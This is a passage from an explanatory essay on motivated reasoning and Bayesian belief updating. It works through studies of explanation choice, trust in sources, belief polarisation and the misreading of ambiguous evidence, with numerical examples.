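Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuaders know the facts when they speak, whereas Aina's must supply their explanations in advance but can still prepare one for each outcome. In one example, a voter thinks it 70% likely that a politician, Bob, will rightfully win an election. The official account is that the count is almost always right. Bob's party says that the authorities will almost certainly report a loss if he rightfully wins, and are equally likely to report a win or a loss if he doesn't. If officials declare Bob the winner, the official account fits the result better, and the voter becomes almost certain that he rightfully won. If they declare that he lost, his party's account fits better, and she becomes 82% confident that he rightfully won.

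Aina shows that this has limits too. Any model's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 1, so a model that fits one outcome well fits the other badly, and a different model can easily fit that one better. For each explanation to be adopted after the outcome it was made for, their two fits must add up to at least 1. Combined with the inequality above, this means that someone who starts at 30% can end up no higher than 60% after either outcome, or 43% after one and 100% after the other. Someone who starts at 50% can end up at 100% after either outcome. A person who already has an explanation is harder to persuade, because any new one must fit the outcome at least as well as the old one.

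Aina applies this to the 2020 US presidential election, which Brody explained by strongly skewed priors. Donald Trump had said well before the vote that it might be rigged. In polls before the vote, Democrats and Republicans differed by 10.9 percentage points in their confidence that their own votes would be counted accurately. Afterwards, the gap was 51.7 points. Republicans also trusted their own state's count much less where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won. We would expect this pattern if people with similar priors chose their explanation based on the result, although disappointment could also produce it. Aina accepts that a proper test would have to account for motives.

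People can also supply their own explanations. A student who likes to think she is clever may leave it open whether grades measure ability or luck, then settle on ability after a good grade and luck after a bad one. Aina points out that this could even be useful to her. In one calculation, a bad result lowers a person's confidence in her ability from 70% to 44% if she makes no excuse for it. When she plans ahead, she considers a demanding task worth attempting if her confidence is above 40%. But when she has to do the task, she gives the effort more weight and needs 51%. Blaming the bad result on luck would keep her confident enough to continue working.

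Averaging helps only with explanations one has thought of. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, imagine an employee who knows that people with MBAs earn more. In their example, ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more, and the degree itself adds nothing. A business school can still make the degree look like the cause by drawing attention to one more variable, work experience. An employer who wants to correct this must point out every common cause, because if any is missing, the others won't fully explain the correlation between the degree and earnings.

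### Do people average or choose?

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this on 193 students at Purdue University. On a screen, each participant saw two carts, A and B, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with known numbers of purple and orange balls. The computer rolled a die to choose between X and Y, tossed a coin to choose the cart, and drew a ball from the chosen urn. Participants saw only the ball's colour and reported how likely it was that the urn was an X. The carts represented two models of how the ball's colour depended on the urn's letter.

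In one problem, urns X and Y were equally likely. Purple balls made up 70% of X and 25% of Y in cart A, and 35% of X and 85% of Y in cart B. The rest were orange. A purple ball has a probability of 0.60 with cart B and 0.475 with cart A, so someone who uses only the better-fitting cart reports a 29% chance of X. Someone who averages each urn's proportions across the two carts reports 49%. An orange ball fits cart A better, and the two methods then give 29% and 51%.

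Everyone worked through nine such problems three times in each of two blocks. In one block, they earned the same small payment whichever urn the computer had chosen. In the other, they earned about 13 cents more if the urn was an X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no evidence for it. In both blocks, more accurate reports raised their chance of winning a separate prize.

Qiao used only the equal-payment block to classify participants, with a statistical model that allowed for mistakes. The model assigned 132 of them (68%) to Bayesian averaging and 33 (17%) to best-fit updating. The other 28 tended to stay at the prior. The payment for X raised the reported chance of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The rise was 8.4 points among best-fit participants and 0.5 among Bayesian ones, with the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

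Qiao's explanation is that a preference can change which model seems to fit. If hoping for X makes a participant give extra weight to X, cart A can seem to fit better than cart B after a purple ball, and the best-fit answer jumps from 29% to 74% or more. For someone who averages, the same preference shifts the weights gradually. When the payments were equal, seven participants gave almost exactly the best-fit answers to this problem. When X paid more, six of them switched to roughly the answers the other cart implied.

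The other evidence for switching is weaker. The effect should be larger when the two carts fit almost equally well, since a slight preference could then change the choice. The estimated effect is larger in those cases, but the difference is not statistically significant. Qiao also included a mirror image of the problem above, in which the better-fitting cart already favoured X, so participants had nothing to gain by switching. Among best-fit participants, the payment raised belief in X by 13.2 points in the original problem and 2.7 in the mirror image. With only 33 people, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

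The mirror image also helps control for participants changing methods between blocks. In most of the problems, best fit makes X less likely than averaging does, so participants who used best fit in one block and drifted towards averaging in the other would seem to have become more hopeful about X. In the mirror image, the same drift would lower their belief in X. Taking the mean across the two problems cancels out this effect and still leaves a rise of about 8 points.

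Whether the updating rule itself made best-fit participants susceptible is less clear. By Qiao's formula, a preference just strong enough to cause a switch in the original problem would also move an averager from 49% to 62% after a purple ball, but the averagers in the experiment hardly moved. So either the payment influenced people who rely on one model more strongly, or something else about them made the difference. Qiao didn't assign anyone to a rule, and suggests testing whether encouraging people to weigh several models would reduce the bias.

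The share of best-fit updaters is also uncertain. When Qiao let the size of people's mistakes differ between types, the estimated share rose to 33%, and the payment's effects became 4.9 points for best-fit participants and 0.1 for Bayesian ones. An earlier experiment by Aina and Florian Schneider found that best-fit updating was the most common rule. Their participants could see what each model implied, while Qiao's had to work this out themselves. When Qiao showed 85 new participants what each model implied, the share of answers within two points of the best-fit answer rose from 5.5% to 10.5%, and the share within two points of the Bayesian answer fell from 29% to 21%. So difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the main reason people settle on one model.

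### Changing a side belief to protect a central one

Sometimes the explanation that saves a belief concerns something the person doesn't care about. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, distinguishes core beliefs, which people want to be true for their own sake, from auxiliary beliefs, which matter to them only through their connection with core ones. In Little's model, a person settles on the conclusion that maximises

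log(plausibility given the evidence) + value of believing it

Suppose somebody else gets Daniel's promotion. Beforehand he thought it 60% likely that he was good enough and, separately, 80% likely that the procedure was fair. He would miss out with probability 0.1 if he was good enough and the procedure was fair, 0.8 if he was good enough and it was unfair, 0.9 if he wasn't good enough and it was fair, and 1 if he wasn't and it was unfair. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

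| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | 9% | 19% |
| Not good enough | 56% | 16% |

The most plausible conclusion is that the procedure was fair and he wasn't good enough. But if his wish to be good enough outweighs a threefold difference in plausibility, he will conclude that he was good enough and the procedure was unfair. He doesn't particularly want to believe that the procedure was unfair, but once he has decided that he was good enough, an unfair procedure is twice as likely as a fair one.

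Little uses the same reasoning to explain why members of advantaged groups can come to believe that they are victims of discrimination. The reasoning also works in the other direction, so a successful person who is uncomfortable with a high opinion of herself can attribute her success to luck. In both cases, a wish of a given strength can shift people's beliefs further when the evidence leaves them less certain.

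However, some suspicion of the procedure is justified. Adding up the entries in the right-hand column shows that Daniel's probability that the procedure was unfair should rise from 20% to 34%, while his probability that he was good enough should fall from 60% to 28%. Little's motivated reasoner accepts the first change but not the second.

### What an auxiliary hypothesis costs

Scientists face the same choice when a prediction fails. A theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, and logic alone can't determine which. Successes are also ambiguous. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* (2025) notes that a prediction may come true only because an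 auxiliary assumption is false.

Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can be rational, so a belief can survive contrary evidence without motivated reasoning. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) applies this to a rainmaking ritual. When no rain comes, believers may conclude that somebody broke a taboo and spoiled the ritual. Whether that is reasonable depends on how probable it was beforehand that the ritual worked and that somebody had broken a taboo.

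Suppose a villager is 90% sure that the ritual works, and thinks there is a 20% chance on any occasion that somebody has spoiled it. An unspoiled ritual that works always brings rain. Otherwise rain comes 30% of the time, as it would anyway. If the ritual works, a dry day requires both a broken taboo and a lack of ordinary rain, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7. If it doesn't work, a dry day has a probability of 0.7. The likelihood ratio is

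(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ 0.7 = 0.2

which is just the prior probability of the excuse. The villager's odds fall from 9 to 1.8, and the probability that the ritual works falls from 90% to 64%. The probability that somebody broke a taboo rises from 20% to 71%. The excuse has saved much of the belief, but at a price. Had broken taboos been rarer, with a prior of 2%, the villager would have fallen to 15%. Rationalisation leaves this price out. The villager notices that a broken taboo would fully explain the dry day, and stays at 90%.

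Each new excuse lowers the villager's confidence again. If every ritual has its own separate 20% chance of being spoiled, a second dry day lowers that confidence from 64% to 26%, and a third lowers it to 7%. If one unknown offender spoils every ritual, the villager's confidence falls only once, to 64%, and stays there however many dry days follow. But the belief has then lost most of its content, because the ritual does no better than chance while the offender remains. To restore that content, the villager would have to find the offender and see whether the ritual works once that person has gone.

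In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to the pull of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin soon found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein. Both suggestions were reasonable because Le Verrier had good grounds for trusting Newton, and both fitted the irregularities they were meant to explain. It took further observations, which could have gone either way, to show that only the first was right.

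The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that it often makes sense to blame the auxiliary hypotheses when a theory has already survived serious tests. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, a psychology paper, follows this advice. The study supported four of its five hypotheses, and the paper attributes the fifth result to faulty auxiliary assumptions because the theories behind it had done well before. It adds that this would become unreasonable if later work supported those assumptions, or if the theories kept failing after researchers replaced the assumptions.

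Some theories can be adjusted in so many ways that it is hard to say what would count against them. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) makes this complaint about the theory that the brain carries out Bayesian inference. According to the paper, when data don't fit, defenders change the priors or decide that the brain only approximates Bayes' rule. The paper's proposed remedy is to specify the priors and the form of approximation before the experiment.

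Without such a commitment, we can penalize a theory for its flexibility by averaging over its versions. Suppose a theory has ten equally likely versions, each predicting a different result with certainty, and a rival theory gave the observed result a probability of 0.5. If we count only the version that fits, the evidence favours the flexible theory by 2 to 1. But nobody knew before the experiment which version to use, so the theory as a whole gave that result a probability of only 0.1, and the evidence favours the rival by 5 to 1.

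## Discounting evidence by doubting its source

The villager had to suppose a broken taboo to explain away the dry day. When evidence comes from another person, you can always explain it away, because that person might be careless, biased or lying. Such doubts are often reasonable. If someone tells you something you have good reason to think false, you should become less confident both in your belief and in that person's reliability.

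Helen is 90% sure that the house she wants to buy has no damp. She thinks there is a 70% chance that her surveyor inspects houses properly, in which case his reports are always right. Otherwise he fills in the form without looking and is equally likely to write "damp" or "dry". For Helen's house, he writes "damp".

| | Prior | Chance of a "damp" report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
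| Dry house, proper inspection | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Dry house, no inspection | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 61% |
| Damp house, proper inspection | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 32% |
| Damp house, no inspection | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 7% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.22, gives the last column. Helen's credence that the house is dry should fall from 90% to 61%, and her trust in the surveyor from 70% to 32%. If he had written "dry", her trust would have risen to 81%. Conservation of expected evidence applies to trust as well, so the average of 32% and 81%, weighted by how likely she thought each report was, equals the 70% she started with.

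Her opinion of the house rightly affects her opinion of the surveyor. A neighbour who was 90% sure the house was damp would read the same report and trust him more, at 81%.

The result also depends on what Helen thinks a bad surveyor does. If bad surveyors always write "damp" to protect themselves from lawsuits, she should stay at 73%. If they always write "dry" to please estate agents, only a proper inspection could have produced this report, and she must accept it completely. Someone who decides what to suspect after reading the report can therefore choose the suspicion that changes her beliefs least, as Daniel did with his two kinds of manager.

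A second visit would help to separate these suspicions. Suppose bad surveyors write at random each time. If the surveyor writes "damp" again, her credence in a dry house falls to 47% and her trust in him recovers to 48%, because a bad surveyor would quite likely have contradicted his first report. If bad surveyors always write "damp", the second report gives her no new evidence.

### Using the same doubt twice

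Helen badly wants the house. She reasons that she now has only 32% trust in the surveyor, so his report shouldn't count for much. She goes back to her original 90% confidence that the house is dry and updates it on a "damp" report from a surveyor she trusts at 32%. Such a report has a probability of 0.34 if the house is dry and 0.66 if it is damp, so her odds that it is dry fall from 9 to about 4.7, which is a probability of 82%.

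The 61% already allowed for the possibility that the surveyor hadn't looked, so Helen has used his report twice, first to discredit him and then, at a discount, to judge the house. Repeating this with the 9% trust her second calculation implies would put her at 88%, and further rounds would bring her ever closer to 90%. Her method also breaks conservation of expected evidence. A "dry" report would have taken her to nearly 99%, so her average posterior is 95%, when it should equal her prior of 90%.

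The 82% would have been correct if Helen's doubts had come from something other than the report. Suppose a former colleague of the surveyor had described his habits, and her trust in him had been 32% before she read the report. She should then have ended at 82% on the house and 9% on the surveyor. So when people say they discount a report because they don't trust its source, we need to know whether they have any reason for distrust besides the report.

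Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. A pre-screener first uses what an expert says to judge how credible the expert is, then uses it again to form a belief about the world. They propose pre-screening as the reason people who disagree about medicine or the climate often disagree about the experts too. Correct updating also links the two disagreements, but it narrows the disagreement about the facts. Helen and her neighbour began 80 percentage points apart, and the surveyor's report should have narrowed the gap to 59 points. If both pre-screen, the gap widens to 81 points.

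Pre-screening also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose a buyer starts at 50% and hires two surveyors like Helen's. The first writes "dry", which takes the buyer to 85%. The second writes "damp", which should return the buyer to 50% and leave both surveyors equally trusted, at 41%. But a pre-screener first lowers their trust in the second surveyor for contradicting what now seems likely, and so falls only to 70%. With the reports in the opposite order, the same person would end at 30%. Hsiaw and Cheng derive lasting disagreements of this kind among people who share the same priors, the same information and the same mistake. Their account doesn't require a directional motive, and the mistake would protect an unwelcome belief just as well.

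### The death penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on discounted evidence. The researchers selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method supported which conclusion. For each study, participants first read a summary of the results, then the details, criticisms and replies.

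Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other study −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. After both studies, supporters reported becoming 1.4 points more convinced that the death penalty deters murder, and opponents 1.8 points less convinced. The same mixed evidence had apparently moved their beliefs further apart, a result known as belief polarisation.

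The details seem to have affected how participants responded. When they had read only a summary, both groups reported that their beliefs had moved toward the study's finding. After they read the methods and criticisms, supporters on average reported a stronger belief in deterrence and opponents a weaker one, whichever study they had just read. A list of criticisms gives readers reasons to discount the study they dislike.

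Lord and colleagues accepted the uneven ratings because they considered it reasonable to think less of a study that contradicts well-founded expectations, as we all do with reports of miraculous herbal cures for cancer. The error, in their view, was that people then used the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

The experiment is famous, but it leaves some doubt about whether people took that step, because it relied on participants' own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and got similar ratings and the same self-reported polarisation. But they point out that no replication that measured attitudes before and after and compared them has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did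 conclude that genuine polarisation occurs, though infrequently.

The original design also had no control group, and everyone saw one study on each side, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of either study. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of favourable and unfavourable studies. Among people with moderate initial views, each pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about as much. Among those with extreme views, the estimated effects were a rise of 0.15 and a fall of 0.31, although the rise was not distinguishable from zero. People can evidently rate a study as poor and still move towards its conclusion, as Helen should.

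Stronger provocation, however, may polarise people. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against the political positions each person cared about most, and reports polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) prove that people who follow Bayes' rule can polarise, as the participants in 1979 may have done. Their proof uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from each factor to whatever it influences. They assume that two people agree on the diagram and on all the probabilities attached to its arrows. The two can differ only in their priors for the factors that have no arrows leading into them.

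In the simplest network, a single arrow runs from the hypothesis to the data. Because the two people agree on that arrow's probabilities, they have the same likelihood ratio and cannot update in opposite directions, whatever their priors. The same holds for any network in which every path from a top factor to the data passes through the hypothesis. They can update in opposite directions only if some background factor can affect the data by a path that bypasses the hypothesis. Two people with different beliefs about that factor can then get different likelihood ratios from the same data.

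Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment by adding the prevailing opinion among experts as a background factor. If the experts are right, studies mostly find the truth. If they are wrong, their bias pulls against the facts and a study could go either way. The chance that a study finds deterrence is then:

| | Experts believe in deterrence | Experts don't |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters | 0.9 | 0.5 |
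| It doesn't | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters crime, and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She reads one study that finds for deterrence, then one that finds against it. If the experts are right, the probability of this pair of results is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.25. The conflicting results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong and, since she thinks they disagree with her, that she is right. Her credence in deterrence rises to 88%. For an opponent with the opposite beliefs, including the belief that most experts believe in deterrence, it falls from 20% to 12%.

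This happens only if each of them thinks the experts probably disagree with them. If the supporter had been 80% sure that the experts agreed with her, the same two studies would have lowered her credence to 69%. If the supporter and the opponent had held the same view of the experts, their credences would have moved in the same direction.

A second network has no biased experts. It sorts the effect of the death penalty into four strengths, from very weak to very strong, and counts the upper two as deterrence. A supporter who expects a very strong effect can dismiss a study finding a very weak one as noise, and with the probabilities in the paper, her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 85%. The background factor here is the exact strength of the effect, which shapes both the data and the answer to the yes-or-no question. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*,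 likewise argue that the kind of polarisation Lord and colleagues reported is consistent with unbiased evaluation.

To test whether such cases were rare, Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the networks that allow divergence, 20,000 times for each set-up. Between 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence. Many people think that supporters and opponents should move towards each other after seeing mixed evidence, which also requires them to update in opposite directions. Any network that rules out rational polarisation therefore rules out this kind of rational convergence too.

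They then gave 417 people a medical version of the problem. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and participants saw how common each disease was among earlier patients. Two tests then pointed to different classes. In one condition, the tests pointed to the most common disease and the rarest, so a Bayesian would dismiss the result for the rarest and become more confident in the likelier class. In another, they pointed to the other two diseases, and a Bayesian would become less confident. In a control condition, the tests indicated only the classes, and confidence should not have changed.

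When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control. In the second condition, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% in the control. So people responded to the structure of the problem. But without the reminder, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain, contrary to Bayes' rule. Many people seem to treat conflicting reports as a reason for caution even when they shouldn't.

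Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out the possibility that the Stanford students had these beliefs about experts. Their networks predict that supporters' belief in deterrence would fall when the study against it came second, but it rose slightly. Lord and colleagues didn't report how much the answers varied, so the rise may be due to chance. If it isn't, supporters showed the same telltale pattern as Ana, counting both a result and its opposite in favour of the same belief.

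### Partial trust in what a source says about itself

Sources often state how reliable they are. A laboratory may advertise that its test catches 90% of infections, and the customer has to decide whether to believe it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model a person who gives such a statement a weight τ and gives the remaining weight to a private alternative theory of where the reports come from. For each possible state of the world, the likelihood this person uses is

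τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

and the rest is Bayes' rule. Helen fits the model with τ = 0.7, a stated claim that the surveyor is always right, and an alternative in which he writes at random.

When someone doubts the source of evidence, their update depends on the size of the stated likelihoods as well as their ratio. In ordinary Bayesian updating, only the ratio matters. Noor and Yang's example is a text message from your sister's number asking for money. Suppose she texts often, and would send such a message with probability 0.8 if she needed money and 0.2 if she didn't. If she hardly ever texts, the probabilities might be 0.008 and 0.002. The ratio is 4 in both cases. But if you think there is a 10% chance that the sender is a scammer who would send the message whether or not she needed money, the ratio falls to 2.9 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.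 The rarer a message would be if it were genuine, the more it suggests another explanation. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which people updated less, on average, when a signal was rarer but had the same likelihood ratio.

Judged by their own beliefs about the source, these listeners obey conservation of expected evidence. But if the source's stated likelihoods are correct, reports arrive at different rates than a listener expects, and an observer who knows the true rates will see the listener's average credence drift. Noor and Yang prove that this drift takes exactly three forms across listeners who share the same distrust but have different priors. They prove this for two possible states and two possible reports, assuming that distrust is never severe enough to move a listener's credence in the opposite direction from the one the stated likelihoods imply.

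They illustrate the three forms with a student who hears an adviser's feedback and wonders whether her research is strong or mediocre. In the table below, the adviser describes the feedback truthfully and the student gives that description half the weight. The last three columns give her average credence that the work is strong after one piece of feedback, for priors of 90%, 50% and 10%. Each average is calculated with the probability that the work is strong set equal to her prior.

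| Form of drift | True chance of praise (strong / mediocre work) | Student's alternative | From 90% | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards one conclusion | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 92.0% | 54.2% | 11.5% |
| Confirmatory updating | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 92.6% | 50% | 7.4% |
| Average base-rate neglect | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1 / 0 | 85.6% | 50% | 14.4% |

In the first row, the adviser is more lenient than the student suspects, so she hears praise more often than she expects and becomes too hopeful, whatever her prior. In the second, she suspects that the feedback is no better than a coin toss, so she underrates accurate feedback. If she is confident, she will mostly hear what she expected and give too little weight to the surprises that should balance those confirmations. In the third, she suspects that the adviser is never wrong, so she takes the feedback too seriously and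 drifts away from her prior. How much she trusts the feedback changes the size of the drift but not its form, which depends only on how the adviser's actual behavior compares with what she suspects.

The second row looks exactly like confirmation bias, but the student doesn't care about being right and applies the same rule to praise and criticism. Her only mistake is underestimating a good adviser. An observer who sees beliefs drift towards their priors therefore can't infer a directional motive from the drift alone.

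Under this model, it is harder to justify both camps becoming more confident after seeing mixed evidence. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty share an alternative theory, a pair of conflicting studies has the same likelihood ratio for everyone, so both camps move in the same direction or neither moves. Noor and Yang show that conflicting studies can strengthen both camps' beliefs only if people's private theories vary with their priors, as when each side suspects researchers of favouring the other. The supporter and opponent described by Jern and colleagues had such suspicions before they read anything. A reader who forms them in response to an unwelcome study is choosing the model to suit the evidence.

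### Distrust or motive in beliefs about the climate

In the United States, Democrats mostly accept that human activity is warming the planet, and Republicans are much less likely to. Many researchers attribute the gap to directional motives, meaning the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that most of the evidence is equally consistent with people on both sides wanting to be accurate but trusting different sources.

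In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. That last group may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists to begin with. In another experiment, researchers showed Republicans eight messages in favour of government action on the climate, and three of the messages reduced support for it. Even the Republicans who reacted this way could have been trying to form an accurate view. If you overhear a well-informed speaker advising people whose interests conflict with yours, it can make sense to do the opposite.

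People who seek accuracy can still end up far from the truth when they update on false information. Druckman and McGrath mention a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory that lowered belief in the scientific consensus among both liberals and conservatives.

Druckman and McGrath count reasoning as accuracy-motivated only if people evaluate new information independently of their prior on the question at issue. Whether people appear to meet this standard can depend on when their trust is measured. Helen's 70% trust in the report before she read it didn't depend on her opinion of the house, but her 32% trust afterwards did. If researchers ask people to rate a climate study after reading it, sceptics will rate it lower even if everyone is a perfect Bayesian. Ratings would be more informative if people gave them before knowing what the study found.

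A person's judgment of a source's reliability may itself be biased, because people have to learn whom to trust. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes an experiment in which agreement with an expert's views on abortion affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their views as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know. Shared values can be a fair sign that someone won't mislead you, but they are weak evidence of medical knowledge. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, and find that small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in trust. Someone could therefore weigh a new report correctly given their trust in its source, even though earlier bias had distorted that trust.

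Evidence that people have a directional goal and evaluate information so as to reach it would count against Druckman and McGrath's explanation. The most direct test is to change the goal while keeping the information and its source the same. They cite one study that did this, using a 2007 American energy law. All participants read the same facts about the law, and some also read that Democrats or Republicans endorsed it. The researchers gave some people an accuracy goal by telling them they would have to justify their position on the law. They told others that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and gave the rest no such instruction. People in the latter two groups supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The endorsements made no difference to people who had been given the accuracy goal.

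If people had treated the endorsements only as information from a source they trusted or distrusted, a request for accuracy should have given them no reason to ignore those endorsements. The result therefore favours a directional motive, but not conclusively, because the request may have made people read the facts more carefully and rely less on party labels as a shortcut. Druckman and McGrath add that participants who expected to justify their party affiliation may have answered out of party loyalty, without believing what they said. Michael Thaler's later experiment on trust in news avoids part of this problem by using messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source.

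## Misreading ambiguous evidence and weighing it unevenly

Helen read her surveyor's report correctly and then doubted the surveyor. People can also protect a belief by misreading the evidence or by giving it too little weight.

Ruth teaches the piano and wonders whether Leo, a new pupil, is talented. In her experience, talented pupils have a good lesson 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, and ordinary pupils do the reverse. A good lesson therefore multiplies the odds that he is talented by 1.5, and a poor one divides them by 1.5. She starts at 50%, and a good first lesson moves her to 60%. Leo is actually an ordinary pupil who had a good day. Most of his lessons will be poor, so Ruth will find out in time if she reads them correctly.

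### Misreading contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who sometimes misreads evidence. Once she leans towards one of two claims, she misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with a fixed probability. She reads supporting signals correctly, and when she is at exactly 50%, she reads all signals correctly. She doesn't know she misreads anything, and she applies Bayes' rule to what she thinks she saw. For example, if Ruth already leans towards thinking Leo is a good musician, she may hear a bold interpretation when he stumbles through a slow movement.

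Suppose she misreads a quarter of the poor lessons as good. In twenty typical lessons, Leo has eight good ones and twelve poor ones. She mistakes three of the poor ones for good, so she counts eleven good and nine poor, and becomes more confident of his talent.

In general, if signals are right with probability θ and she misreads a share q of the contrary ones, then while her lean is false she will see support for it with probability

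(1 − θ) + qθ

Suppose a person holds a false belief, each signal is right with probability θ, and the person misreads a signal against the belief as support with probability q. On average, they will see more than half of the signals as support when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ). This threshold rises with the accuracy of the signals, from one in six when they are right 60% of the time to one in three when they are right 75% of the time.

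Below the threshold, Ruth will eventually settle on the truth, even if she first leans the wrong way. Above it, she may become permanently certain of something false. Someone who starts at 50% has an 18% chance of this if she misreads a quarter of contrary signals, and a 34% chance if she misreads half. Ruth's chances are higher, at 32% and 72%, because the first lesson has already misled her.

Rabin and Schrag add that overlooking contrary evidence would have similar effects to misreading it, though Ruth would have to overlook more than she would have to misread. In ten typical lessons, six poor and four good, she would have to overlook more than two of the poor ones before the good ones outnumbered the poor ones she still counted. The threshold is therefore one in three poor lessons for overlooking, compared with one in six for misreading.

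A friend who knew about Ruth's habit should be less confident of Leo's talent than she is. Sometimes the friend should even believe the opposite, because every lesson Ruth calls poor was poor, while many she calls good weren't. If signals are right 60% of the time and a person misreads half of the contrary ones, there is a 27% chance that after fifty signals she will favour one view when a friend who knew about her misreading should favour the other. On average, though, her best guess is still more likely to be right than wrong. People who have only recently changed their minds probably have more support for their new view than they realise, because they misread evidence for it while they held the old one.

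### Counting an interpretation as new evidence

Rabin and Schrag assume a rate of misreading. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a reason for it. Some evidence is ambiguous, and it makes sense to use existing beliefs to interpret it. If Leo plays with feeling but hits many wrong notes, and Ruth must decide on the spot whether to give him a harder piece, she can reasonably rely on her opinion of his talent. She goes wrong if she later remembers a good lesson and forgets that she called it good only because she thought he was talented. She has then counted her opinion twice, much as Marta did with her brother's café.

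In the paper's example, clear signals are right two thirds of the time, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two people start out 75% and 25% confident in a claim. They see three clear signals for it, one clear signal against it, and five ambiguous signals that are equally likely whether or not the claim is true. They should ignore the ambiguous signals and move to 92% and 57%. Instead, each person counts every ambiguous signal as a clear one supporting the view they hold at the time. With the signals in the order the paper gives, they end at 99.7% and 4%.

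The threshold is the same as in Rabin and Schrag's model, with the share of evidence that is ambiguous replacing the rate of misreading. If clear signals are right 60% of the time and more than one signal in six is ambiguous, a person can end up permanently convinced of a falsehood. Fryer and colleagues prove that classifying ambiguous cases by what one already believes is nevertheless close to optimal for someone who cares mainly about getting each immediate decision right. Someone who gives more weight to future decisions would do better to classify ambiguous cases at random for a while, and only later by what she believes. Anyone able to remember which cases were ambiguous could leave them out.

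An experiment that John Darley and Paget Gross published in 1983 fits both models. Seventy undergraduates judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl after seeing her in either a poor or a prosperous neighbourhood. Those who saw nothing else placed her at grade 3.90 on average if the neighbourhood was poor and 4.29 if it was prosperous. The rest also watched a video, the same for both neighbourhoods, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Their average estimates were 3.71 and 4.67, more than doubling the gap. Rabin and Schrag consider this better evidence than the death penalty experiment because the researchers created the initial beliefs. People who already disagree about the death penalty may also read studies differently for reasons unrelated to their current beliefs. The students also had no obvious stake in how well the girl could read. But Fryer and colleagues note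 that the video pushed opinions apart on only four of the eight measures.

Their own experiment had 608 participants, who read six summaries of real research on climate change and six on the death penalty. They rated what each summary showed on a scale from −8 to 8, and rated their own belief on the same scale before and after reading each set. A one-point difference in prior belief was associated with a difference of 0.05 to 0.13 points in how people rated a summary, or roughly one or two points between people at opposite ends of the scale.

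The evidence that this drove beliefs apart is weaker. On climate change, 23% of participants moved further from the middle of the scale, and on the death penalty 31% did. Overall, 46% did so on at least one topic, or 55% if distance is measured from the average belief instead. Some of this movement may be noise, because people often give slightly different answers to the same question, and nobody in the experiment answered twice without reading anything in between. The spread of beliefs grew significantly only for climate change. Participants tended to exaggerate the summaries they agreed with and showed little sign of misreading the ones they disagreed with, whereas Rabin and Schrag assume the opposite. Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too little data to be sure of this.

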